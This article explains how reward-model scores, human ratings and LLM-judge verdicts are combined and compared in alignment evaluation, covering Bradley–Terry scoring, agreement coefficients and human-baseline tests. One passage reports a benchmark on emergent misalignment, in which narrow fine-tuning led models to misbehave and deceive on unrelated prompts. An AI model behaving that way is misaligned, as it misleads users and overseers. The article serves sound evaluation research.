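# Combining reward-model scores, human ratings and LLM-judge results to assess how well a language model is aligned

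## The three signals and what each one measures

Alignment evaluation means checking whether a language model behaves as its developers and users intend, for example whether it answers accurately and refuses the requests it should. Developers can't measure this directly, so they collect evidence about individual responses, most of which comes in three forms. A reward model is trained on preference data to give a response a single numerical score, and developers use it mainly to train other models. A human rating is a person's verdict on a response. An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluators prompt to score responses or choose between them, usually against written criteria.

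Reward-model scores, human ratings and LLM-judge results are each a signal, meaning one source of evidence about a response or a model. Evaluators use them to estimate the target quality, such as the share of a model's responses that qualified people would accept. Automated signals are cheap and fast, while careful human ratings are slow and expensive, so a typical evaluation has many automated scores and few human ratings. Evaluators therefore want to combine them, but the signals measure different things, so combining them sensibly requires knowing what each one measures.

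### One response, three numbers

In this invented example, someone who takes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe. The chatbot answers that an occasional tablet is usually fine, that regular use can raise blood pressure and strain the kidneys, and that a pharmacist can advise. A reward model scores the answer 2.3. A pharmacist rates it 4 out of 5. An LLM judge checks it against four written criteria and marks three as met and one as unmet, because the chatbot didn't ask about existing kidney disease.

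The reward-model score of 2.3 is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same question. The comparison predicts which answer the people who labeled the training data would have picked. The human rating of 4 is one pharmacist's opinion, on a scale whose steps the pharmacist had to interpret. The LLM judge's result of three out of four records which items on a list the answer covers, based on that model's interpretation of the items. An answer could do well on one of these measures and badly on another even if all three are working properly.

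The same split appears in real data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had 87 participants compare pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the participant. Where participants had a clear preference, they picked this personalised answer 45.0% of the time. An LLM judge (GPT-5.2) picked it in 67.2% of cases, and Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model, in 81.1%, although the researchers gave both models the stored facts. The text of an answer shows that it is personalised, but not whether the person wanted that.

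### Reward scores are about differences

Most reward models learn from pairs. An annotator sees two responses to one prompt and picks one, and training looks for scores that make the recorded picks probable. The link between scores and picks is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for paired comparisons:

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

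Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scores, and σ, the sigmoid, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. If a rival answer to the ibuprofen question scores 1.2, the gap is 1.1 and the formula gives 75%, so annotators should choose the first answer three times in four. Each further 1.1 triples the odds, so a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all pairs. This term is 0.29 when the chosen answer scores 1.1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.39 when it scores 1.1 lower.

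*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several limitations of the formula: it does not allow for ties, it assumes that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and it combines every quality into one number, so a safe but unhelpful answer can score the same as a helpful but risky one.

What matters most for evaluation, though, is that the predictions depend only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 5 to both scores changes no prediction, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) states formally that if a reward function r(x, y) fits the preference data for prompts x and responses y, then r(x, y) + C(x) fits equally well for any C. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for two systems, A and B, that answer the same three prompts.

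| Prompt | A | B | A − B | Constant added | A, shifted | B, shifted | A − B, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | +5 | 7.3 | 6.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 | −2 | −1.4 | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| 3 | −1.2 | −2.0 | 0.8 | +1 | −0.2 | −1.0 | 0.8 |
| Mean | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.50 | | 1.90 | 1.40 | 0.50 |

Both versions have the same training loss, so the preference data cannot be used to choose between them. A's answer to prompt 2 scores 2.6 higher than B's answer to prompt 3 in the original scores, but 0.4 lower in the shifted ones. The average gap between the systems is 0.50 in both versions, because the constants cancel when both systems answer the same prompts.

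A developer can therefore compare two systems with one reward model on one set of prompts. An average of 3.1 from one reward model can't be meaningfully compared with an average of 1.7 from another, because the constants differ and often the units do too. Of the six reward models central to the experiments in *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), three had learned from pairwise choices and three from numerical ratings. Elo-type leaderboard ratings need the same caution. They come from a Bradley–Terry fit on a stretched scale, where a gap of 1.1 becomes about 191 points, and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) warns that ratings from separate fits cannot simply be subtracted. A single score is also not the probability that a response is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that uses such as safety filtering need a further calibration step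 to turn scores into probabilities.

Some developers fix the constant during training. *Helping or Herding?* adds a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls them towards opposite sides of zero. Without this penalty, taking the median or minimum over several reward models would make no sense. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses the same term in a reward model for mathematical reasoning. A drawback is that the penalty pulls a pair of excellent answers and a pair of poor ones towards the same midpoint.

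Subtracting each prompt's average score discards some information, because the constant a reward model adds to all scores for a prompt is not random in practice, even though the training loss leaves it arbitrary. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled responses to 378 prompts and kept the 30% with the highest raw scores. On a scale from 0 to 4, people had rated the kept responses at 3.20 to 3.33 on average, against 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted from each score the average for its prompt, estimated from separate responses. The rankings within each prompt stayed the same, but the mean rating of the kept set fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Raw scores therefore carry some information about which prompts received good answers, but they are not a reliable basis for a fixed pass mark. For five of the six reward models, a cut-off that kept 30% of responses in one half of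 the data kept 46 to 60% in a different dataset.

### Who gives a human rating, and in what format

In a pairwise choice, a rater sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better one, sometimes with an option for a tie or for "slightly better". On an absolute scale, the rater scores a single response, commonly from 1 to 5. A response can win a pairwise choice even when both responses are bad, so even a high win rate can't establish that a model is acceptable. Absolute scores can establish this if raters agree on what each score means.

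Human annotators often use the same rating scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts made aesthetic judgements using both scores and pairwise choices. Annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and one annotator used the extreme scores 1 and 5 for 10% of items while another used them for 81%. Rankings from pairwise choices were slightly closer to the group's consensus than rankings from scores.

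The choice of rater probably matters more than the format. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had communication experts, crowd workers and language models label the same 200 supportive conversations on 21 questions. The experts agreed with one another more than crowd workers agreed with them. Across the questions, the experts' agreement with one another had a correlation of 0.67 with their agreement with the language models, but only 0.17 with their agreement with crowd workers. Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Experts' agreement on a question therefore poorly predicts whether crowd workers will agree with them.

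Asking crowd workers about their expertise may not help. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), annotators decided whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. Crowd workers who declared expertise in English were 68.5% accurate, compared with 69.0% for those who didn't and 80.8% for student annotators hired locally. The paper's explanation is that the recruitment platform's description of "English language" expertise did not convey what linguistics is.

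Users know what they wanted from the answer, which no expert does, but they also bring expectations. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave 162 people one of six models and a landing page that described it accurately, oversold it or undersold it. After three tasks, people who had seen the page that oversold their model still thought more highly of it. The quality of people's work depended on the model's capability, not on the page. Their impressions changed according to whether the model had met their expectations, with no detectable relation to performance. These people were rating a model as a whole. Expectations have less room to affect a rating of a single response when the rater doesn't know which model wrote it. Public preference votes fall somewhere between these two kinds of rating.

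"Human-rated" thus describes several different measurements. A pharmacist's rating helps show whether the ibuprofen answer was safe, and a patient's helps show whether it was understandable and welcome.

### Formats for LLM judges

LLM judges use the same two formats, absolute scoring and pairwise comparison, as well as criterion-by-criterion scoring. Landesberg's absolute-scoring prompt, printed in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), tells the judge to consider helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness and to return a single integer from 0 to 100. The pairwise version shows two responses to one question and asks the judge to choose A, B or a tie. In criterion-by-criterion scoring, the evaluator supplies a list of requirements, collects a verdict on each and adds them up. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations described in *Agreement Without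 Alignment* (2026), scores responses this way, using criteria written by physicians.

*PersEvalBench* (2026) tested five judges on 403 pairs in which one response used a person's history appropriately and the other contained a known error. When the judges scored each response separately from 1 to 5, the appropriate response scored higher in 63.0% of pairs, the two tied in 35.9%, and the judge ranked them wrongly in about 1%. When the judges compared the two responses directly, they chose correctly in 89.0% of cases. On this evidence, separate scoring often fails to distinguish the responses but rarely ranks them wrongly. Forcing a choice resolves most of the ties but produces more wrong rankings.

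Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They gave lower-quality responses superficial features that judges favour, which flipped pairwise preferences in about 35% of cases and absolute scores in only 9%. Perhaps side-by-side comparison makes a judge sensitive to small differences, whether real or cosmetic. The order of presentation can also change the verdict. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict on the significance and clarity of research ideas in only 72 to 76% of cases after the researchers swapped the order. Careful evaluators therefore run both orders. *SCAN* (2025) avoids pairwise judging because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of models. For 50 models, each prompt needs 50 absolute scores or 1,225 comparisons.

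Criteria make a verdict easier to check, but judges can still differ in how strictly they apply them. Rao and Callison-Burch's *Autorubric* (2026) compares two LLM judges on 2,793 met-or-unmet verdicts. The judges disagreed on 600, and in 452 of those Gemini 3 Flash marked the criterion met while Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked it unmet. Random errors would have split evenly, so Gemini 3 Flash is the more lenient judge.

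Written criteria also leave out things that human raters know. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges came closest to human scores when a criterion referred to something visible in the text, and were further off when its meaning depended on a convention, such as grading an essay against what other language learners write. The judges may have read the criteria literally, but the paper also lists shared training and a tendency to avoid top marks as possible explanations, and its data cannot separate the three.

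### Why target quality stays out of sight

The pharmacist's 4 is also only indirect evidence of the target quality, which concerns what qualified people in general would accept across all the responses the model might give. Nobody has their verdicts on all those responses. Social scientists call a quantity of this kind a construct, and they can measure it only through indicators. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) distinguishes errors that belong to a particular question, such as confusing wording, from errors of circumstance, such as a tired participant. Researchers can't check an indicator against the construct itself, but they can check whether indicators of one construct move together, and whether they do so more than indicators of separate constructs.

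Human ratings contain some error, since people don't always make the same choice twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. They repeated 73.9% of their strong preferences and 58.6% of their slight ones. The sample is small, but an automated signal that matches a single human choice about 70% of the time may be doing about as well as the same person would on another day.

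Raters also differ from one another in a steady way. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, separate the components with a Rasch model, a tool from educational and psychological testing. For rater j, who must give object n either category k or the category just below it on question i:

$$\log \frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

θ is the property of interest. The other terms describe how it is measured: δ is how demanding the question is, α is how severe the rater is, and τ is how high the bar is for that category. In an invented example, if a mild rater is exactly undecided between giving a response a 3 and a 4, a rater whose severity is 1 higher would choose the 4 with a probability of only 27%. Two kinds of rater can also produce similar rankings even though their numbers mean different things. When Sachdeva and Boudol fitted the model to ratings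 of hate speech, the scale they derived from nine language models ordered the comments almost as the human scale did (a rank correlation of 0.92), but it placed the most severe questions, on violence and genocide, much further apart.

A signal's error has two components, bias and variance. Bias is the average amount by which the signal is above or below the target quality. Variance is how much the result would vary if the evaluator repeated the measurement with other raters, prompts or runs. A biased signal can still correlate well with the target quality. The judge in *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks* (2026) typically scored 0.1 to 0.3 points below the human average but ranked the models in the same order. This offset doesn't affect the ranking, but it could change whether a model passes a threshold.

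A confidence interval is a range computed from a sample by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. In an invented example, pharmacists accept 160 of 200 responses, which gives an estimated acceptance rate of 80% and an interval from about 74.5% to 85.5%. An LLM judge accepts 17,600 of 20,000 responses, or 88%, with an interval from 87.5% to 88.5%. The judge's interval is about twelve times narrower, but it only describes how often this judge would accept similar responses. Collecting more of the judge's ratings would reduce the variance of the estimate but not its bias.

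Some of the variation among raters reflects real differences of opinion rather than error. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and 25 choices for each of 500 pairs of responses. People often disagreed widely. Scores from reward models and LLM judges correlated less strongly with the average human rating on responses that divided people, and also on responses of similar quality. Part of the drop on responses of similar quality occurs because their average ratings are nearly equal, which leaves little variation for scores to correlate with. When opinion is truly divided, the average represents few of the raters, so the definition of target quality has to specify whose acceptance counts.

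### Where the signals get their labels

Reward models and LLM judges both depend on human ratings, so errors in those ratings carry over to the other two signals. Reward models learn from labels that people or LLM judges supply. Evaluators trust LLM judges because their verdicts matched human ones in earlier tests. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites work by Zheng and colleagues in which strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks. The usual practice is to score outputs with an LLM judge and have people check a subset, as Morabito and colleagues did when they used GPT-5 to score output quality.

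Length is a likely example. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* fitted a formula to its participants' clear preferences, and the two largest weights were for having more headings and being longer, ahead of anything to do with memory. Longer answers may well be better, but a reward model that learns from such choices will favor length whether or not they are, and a judge selected for agreement with those choices may do the same. Some datasets are also used for both training and evaluation. For four of the six main reward models in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's study, the documentation lists one of two public rating sets, HelpSteer or HelpSteer2, as training data, and the study itself uses both sets for evaluation. When signals draw on so much of the same data, they can agree because they reflect the same ratings, not because they independently support the same conclusion.

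In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that reward models and evaluation metrics, the automated measures developers use to monitor output quality, do the same job because both take a text and return a score for how good it is. He adds that researchers in the two fields barely read each other's work, despite the fields' common origins. Metrics tend to be narrow, with definitions that carry over between organisations, while reward models have to cover everything from style to refusals under one developer's policies.

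To test how separate the fields are, Gehrmann sampled up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025 and classified the works they cite by keywords in titles and abstracts. Fewer than 10% of all citations went from one field to another, while almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to other reward-model work. The method is crude, since it doesn't count a cited paper on evaluation that never uses the word "metric", and the sample held too few papers on LLM judges to support a conclusion about them.

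Gehrmann ran two small experiments alongside the count. The first tested CometKiwi, a 550-million-parameter translation metric from 2022, on the hard part of a reward-model benchmark, where the task is to identify the translation that people rated higher. CometKiwi scored 86% for English into Chinese, against 80% for GPT-4o, and came within a point of the best model for English into German. It did much worse into English, with 59% against 71% from German and 77% from Chinese. In the second experiment, models judged whether summaries were attributable to their source articles, using SEAHORSE, a large collection of human judgements of summaries. A model trained on that collection reached a correlation of 0.59 with the human labels, compared with 0.50 for the best prompted language model. Two of the language models agreed with each other in 89% of cases, although human raters had agreed in only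 73%.

Both experiments compared against prompted language models from 2025 or earlier, which are LLM judges rather than Bradley–Terry reward models. The results support the claim that a small specialised scorer can match or beat a general one on a well-defined task with its own training data, which is narrower than the claim in the paper's title. Gehrmann recommends that the fields share methods and test on each other's benchmarks, but does not recommend merging them, because a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). A score that developers train a model to raise is therefore a poor check on whether the training worked.

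## How agreement between signals is measured

Evaluators usually justify an automated signal by showing that it agrees with human ratings. In Gehrmann's summary experiment, two language models agreed with each other in 89% of cases and human raters in 73%. Percentages like these are hard to interpret on their own, because two raters who both answer "fine" almost every time will agree almost every time, even if neither has read the responses. Agreement coefficients therefore measure how much raters agree beyond chance.

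### Agreement beyond chance

Percentage agreement is the share of responses that two raters label the same way. In an invented example, people label 50 of 1,000 responses harmful. An LLM judge flags 20 of those 50 and wrongly flags 20 others.

| | People: harmful | People: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Judge does not flag | 30 | 930 | 960 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

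The LLM judge agrees with human raters on 950 of 1,000 responses, or 95%, but it misses 30 of the 50 harmful ones. A judge that never flagged any response would also reach 95% agreement.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, separates the two judges:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if each rater assigned "harmful" labels at random but at their own overall rate. People call 5% of the responses harmful and the judge flags 4%, so $p_e$ = 0.05 × 0.04 + 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.914, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.914) / (1 − 0.914), or about 0.42. For the judge that never flags anything, $p_e$ is 0.95, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

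Kappa also depends on how common harmful responses are. Suppose the first judge still catches 40% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2.1% of the rest, but only 5 responses in 1,000 are harmful. Its percentage agreement rises to 97.6%, while its kappa falls to 0.14. Kappa changes even though the judge's error rates are the same, so kappas from datasets with different rates of harm are not directly comparable. Reporting the counts of missed and wrongly flagged responses alongside kappa is useful, since neither kappa nor percentage agreement shows them.

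Cohen's kappa handles two raters and unordered categories. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with scales on which some disagreements are larger than others:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same response, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole collection. The evaluator chooses how to measure disagreement. For labels, it is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. For scores from 1 to 5, it can be the squared difference, which makes a 1 against a 5 count sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. In the example above, alpha is also about 0.42. For the judge that never flags anything,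 it is −0.03, because alpha counts a difference in the raters' overall rates as disagreement.

Rank correlation measures only how similarly two sets of scores order the same items. Spearman's version replaces each score with its rank and correlates the ranks. Kendall's version is the share of item pairs that the two sets order the same way minus the share they order differently. Suppose people give four responses scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5, and an LLM judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The rank correlation is 1, Krippendorff's alpha with squared differences is 0.71, and the percentage of exact matches is 0. Rank correlation is therefore suited to choosing the best of several responses, but not to deciding whether responses clear a pass mark.

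A study from IBM Research shows how easily these figures can be misread. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*, Azmat, Abbas and colleagues (2025) compared five ways of making a model's responses less harmful. A panel of three LLM judges and a panel of three reward models each voted on whether the original or revised version of each response was better. In results averaged over three base models, both panels ranked granite-aligner first on all six benchmarks. Yet the judges seemed to agree least about this method. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, granite-aligner's versions won 99.5% of the LLM judges' majority votes, but alpha was 0.07. The method with the lowest win rate there, 33%, had an alpha of 0.28. The paper concludes that judges agree more often when the response to be corrected contains harm. The base rate is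 at least as likely an explanation, because when nearly every vote goes the same way, $D_e$ is tiny and a few stray votes are enough to bring alpha close to zero.

The paper also reports that the reward models agreed more than the LLM judges, with an alpha of 0.43 against 0.28, but these numbers don't appear to be comparable. When alpha is calculated separately for each of the 90 combinations of base model, method and benchmark, the LLM judges average 0.28, which matches the reported figure. The reward models average only 0.23, so on a like-for-like basis the LLM judges agreed slightly more. None of the reward models' separate alphas exceeds 0.42, so the reported 0.43 probably comes from pooling all the votes before calculating alpha. Pooling mixes methods that nearly always win with methods that often lose, which raises $D_e$ and therefore alpha.

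### Single responses and the ordering of models

Evaluators often care more about which model is better than about any one response, and two signals can agree much more on one of these questions than on the other. In another example with invented numbers, models A and B answer the same 100 prompts, and people prefer A's answer in 70 cases. Two judges each match the human choice in 65 cases.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
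|---|---|---|
| Matches people where they prefer A (70 prompts) | 46 | 38 |
| Matches people where they prefer B (30 prompts) | 19 | 27 |
| Percentage agreement | 65% | 65% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Prompts on which the judge prefers A | 57 | 41 |

Judge 1 makes mistakes at about the same rate in both directions, so it still ranks A first, though by a smaller margin than people do. Judge 2 has a higher kappa, but its mistakes mostly favour B, perhaps because B writes longer answers, so it wrongly ranks B first. Weak agreement on single responses is therefore tolerable if the errors are unrelated to which model wrote the response. Averaging over many responses cancels out such errors but does not remove a bias towards one model.

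Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, report a case that resembles Judge 1. They trained a model to write research plans and had machine-learning experts compare its plans with the untrained version's on 100 research goals, with three experts per goal. The experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons. The majority vote of three leading language models matched the experts' consensus with a kappa of only 0.297, but the language models' average scores also favoured the trained model. The researchers conclude that automated grading is noisy for single plans but useful in aggregate. That is plausible, but it rests on one pair of models, which a judge choosing at random would rank correctly half the time.

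Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues made a larger comparison in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026), which presents a benchmark for emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated prompts. The researchers trained eight open-weight models on 13 narrow-task datasets and measured how much eight kinds of misbehaviour increased. Two judges, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini, scored every response from 0 to 100, and scores below 30 counted as misaligned. The judges' verdicts on whether single responses were misaligned had a kappa of 0.80, averaged over the eight behaviours. Both judges ranked the eight models in the same order.

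The identical ordering is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the models' average increases ranged from almost nothing (0.001) to more than half of the largest possible increase (0.565), and judges need little precision to order models that far apart. Four models were close together, between 0.197 and 0.236. When the researchers varied the cut-offs for counting a response as coherent or as misaligned, neighbours within this group sometimes swapped places, while the other four models never changed rank. With eight models, one swap of neighbours lowers Spearman's correlation only to 0.976, so the correlation can be almost perfect even when it is unclear which of two similar models is better.

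Agreement between judges also doesn't establish that they are right. One person labelled 425 responses for the benchmark. On the held-out test part of this sample, the two judges' kappas with the human labels were 0.59 and 0.60, well below the 0.80 between the judges. For deception they were only 0.44 and 0.36. The sample's deliberately high share of hard cases probably doesn't explain the gap. When Domingues and colleagues weighted the cases back to their real frequencies, agreement fell further, although this estimate is imprecise and comes from the labels they used to choose the judges. The judges may share errors, or the single annotator may be unusual, and there isn't enough data to tell which. There is also no human ordering of the eight models to compare with the judges' ordering.

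### A fair human baseline

An agreement coefficient of 0.6 between a judge and human labels is hard to assess without knowing what coefficient a person would have achieved. Researchers usually merge several people's ratings of an item into one pooled label, such as the median or the majority vote, and measure the judge's agreement with that label. They then compare the result with the agreement among the human raters. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* that this comparison favours the judge because pooling cancels some of the individual raters' errors. The judge is therefore compared with less noisy labels than the raters, who are compared with one another.

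Suppose four raters each choose the correct one of two labels 80% of the time, and make their errors independently. Any two of them agree on 68% of items, but each agrees with the majority of the other three on 74%. A judge exactly as good as the raters would also score 74% against a three-person majority, so comparing its score with the 68% agreement between pairs of raters would make it appear better than the raters.

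He and colleagues therefore give people the same advantage. They hold out each rater in turn, pool the other raters' ratings, and measure how well the held-out rater agrees with the pooled label. They applied the method to three existing software engineering datasets: 1,163 summaries of code with three ratings each, 400 descriptions of code changes (commit messages) with six ratings each, and 124 pieces of code that nine students rated for readability. For each dataset, they used the scores of the judge that the original study had found best. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for four of their nine comparisons.

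| What people rated | Judge | Judge and pooled label | Raters with one another | Held-out rater and the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content of summaries (Java code) | GPT-4-turbo | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Commit messages: what changed | GPT-4 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Commit messages: why it changed | GPT-4 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Readability of code | Mistral Large | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

The judge fell short of the held-out rater in all nine comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.30. The readability gap of 0.12 could be due to chance, since that dataset is small. In the last two rows, the judge appears to outperform people only when the baseline is something other than the held-out rater.

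A single coefficient also mixes clear items with contested ones. He and colleagues sorted the items into groups of high, partial and low human consensus. For the commit messages, high consensus means that all six raters gave the same score, partial means that their scores spanned one point, and low means that they spanned two or more. Nearly half the messages were in the low group. Alpha among the raters in that group was 0.24 for what changed and 0.40 for why, compared with 0.57 and 0.69 overall.

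Judges often looked better than people on these contested items. For the "why" scores of contested messages, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled label was 0.63, while the raters' agreement with each other was 0.40. Most of this gap came from the unequal comparison, because the held-out rater reached 0.57 and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

For the content of code summaries, the lead survived. On contested summaries, GPT-4-turbo reached 0.41 to 0.45, and held-out raters were close to zero. But the researchers had classed these summaries as contested precisely because these raters disagreed about them, so the raters were bound to score badly. The judge's scores had played no part in the selection. Two controls deal with this problem:

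- Where an item has six raters, the ratings of three decide whether it is contested, and the other three supply the human baseline. For the contested "why" scores, this reduced GPT-4's lead to 0.03.
- Where an item has only three raters, one person takes the judge's place, and the other two decide by their disagreement which items are contested. On the summaries, this person "beat" the other two by 0.48 for Java code and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo, scored on the same items against the same two raters, led by only 0.26 and 0.30.

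A person with no special ability shows a larger lead than the model did, so the model's lead is not evidence that it judges contested summaries better than people do.

Newer models didn't consistently do better. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.54 on what changed in a commit, above GPT-4's 0.41, but only 0.60 on why it changed, below GPT-4's 0.75. One automated method, CodeVisionary, may have exceeded an individual rater. It uses several language-model agents that negotiate a score, and it reached 0.52 on readability, against 0.40 for a held-out student. Its lead was significant under a stricter version of the test, but the students agreed so little with one another about readability that 0.40 is easy to exceed.

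He and colleagues also propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA), for ranking judges. For each item i, C is the average distance between two people's ratings, D is the average distance between the judge's rating and a person's, and R is the distance that a random scorer would have from people:

$$\text{HCA} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(R_i - D_i)}{\sum_i w_i\,(R_i - C_i)}, \qquad w_i = \max(0,\; R_i - C_i)$$

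The measure is scaled so that a random scorer gets 0 and a score of 1 matches the level of agreement among people. Each item's weight w is large when people agree on its rating and zero when they agree no better than random scores would. In the paper's worked example, three people rate one item 5, 5, 5, another 4, 4, 3 and a third 1, 3, 5. The weights are 2, 0.67 and 0, so the third item does not affect the score. A judge that gives 4 to each of the first two items scores 0.60. The measure needs no pooled label or hand-set strata, but it ignores items on which people are sharply divided. A score above 1 means only that the judge is closer to the typical rating than people are to one another.

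### A test for replacing a human annotator

The held-out rater also underlies a procedure for deciding whether an LLM can stand in for human annotators. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, require at least three annotators who have labelled the same 50 to 100 items. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Remove one annotator, and score how closely that person matches the remaining annotators on each item. Score the LLM in the same way.
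2. Find the share of items on which the LLM is at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the LLM. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the LLM's share is significantly greater than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the lower cost of using an LLM.
4. Repeat for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. If the LLM wins against at least half the annotators, it passes.

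Calderon and colleagues set the allowance, ε, at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. With ε at 0.2 and enough items, an LLM can pass even if the expert's share is 15 percentage points higher. A pass therefore means that the LLM is good enough given its lower cost, which is a weaker claim than that it is as good as an expert.

The study tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of these at least one model passed with some form of prompting. The exception was MT-Bench, where experts compare two conversations between a user and a chatbot, the task closest to everyday alignment evaluation. GPT-4o was the best model on MT-Bench when prompts contained no examples. It was at least as close to the other experts as the removed expert was on 77% of items, but it did not win against any expert. Each expert rated only 82 items on average, so the test had limited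 power to detect an advantage. Results also varied within datasets. On a dataset of skin-lesion images, every model passed on questions about colour but struggled with shape and borders.

The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of judges. On SummEval, where experts rate summaries from 1 to 5, the scores of the small open model Mistral-v3 correlated with human scores at 0.12, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o. But Mistral-v3 was at least as close to the panel as the removed expert was on 62% of items, and GPT-4o on 48%. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to an imbalance in the scores. When most summaries get the same score, a judge can usually be close to the panel by giving that score, without distinguishing good summaries from bad ones.

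When people disagree, their test and the analysis by He and colleagues err in opposite directions. Comparing a judge with a pooled label makes the judge look better than it is on contested items. In the annotator test, disagreement among the remaining annotators makes it hard to establish whether the LLM or the excluded annotator is closer to them, so the LLM tends to fail even if it is no worse than a person. A failed test on a contested task is therefore weak evidence against the judge.

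*AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the idea to datasets in which different people labelled different items. It compares the agreement within a mixed panel of people and an LLM with the agreement within an all-human panel, and about 100 items are often enough. The paper recommends reporting the human agreement alongside the test result, because an LLM can match a panel whose labels are mostly noise. It also notes that the test cannot detect errors the LLM shares with the annotators.

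### Twenty-five ratings for every response

With three to nine raters, it is hard to tell whether an item divides people in general or only the few who happened to rate it. Jiang and colleagues made this easier by collecting 25 ratings per response. Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains 26,070 open-ended requests that users had sent to a chatbot, each with many possible good answers. For the rating study, they took 50 of these requests and 15 responses to each, and collected 18,750 scores from 1 to 5. They also collected 12,500 choices between paired responses, 25 per pair.

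One study compared the average human rating with scores from six leading reward models and four LLM judges, including GPT-4o. The judges scored both overall quality and a combination of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The study also tested 56 ordinary language models, using the probability each model assigned to a response as its score.

They then repeated the comparison on subsets. To find responses of similar quality, they removed those with unusually high or low average ratings, using progressively stricter cut-offs. For pairs, they kept the 60% to 95% that were most often rated as similar. To find responses that divided raters, they used Shannon entropy, which is 0 when all 25 raters give the same score and highest when the five possible scores are equally common. They kept the 2% to 16% of responses with the highest entropy. For pairs, they calculated the share of votes for the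 less popular response, counting each tie as half a vote for each response. If 10 raters prefer the first response, 10 prefer the second and 5 call it a tie, this share is 50%.

The drop in correlation described earlier appeared for single scores and for pairs, and ordinary language models showed it too. Other ways of choosing the subsets gave the same result. Jiang and colleagues argue that this matters for training because if people like two answers equally on average but a reward model scores one much higher, a model trained on those scores will learn to favour that answer.

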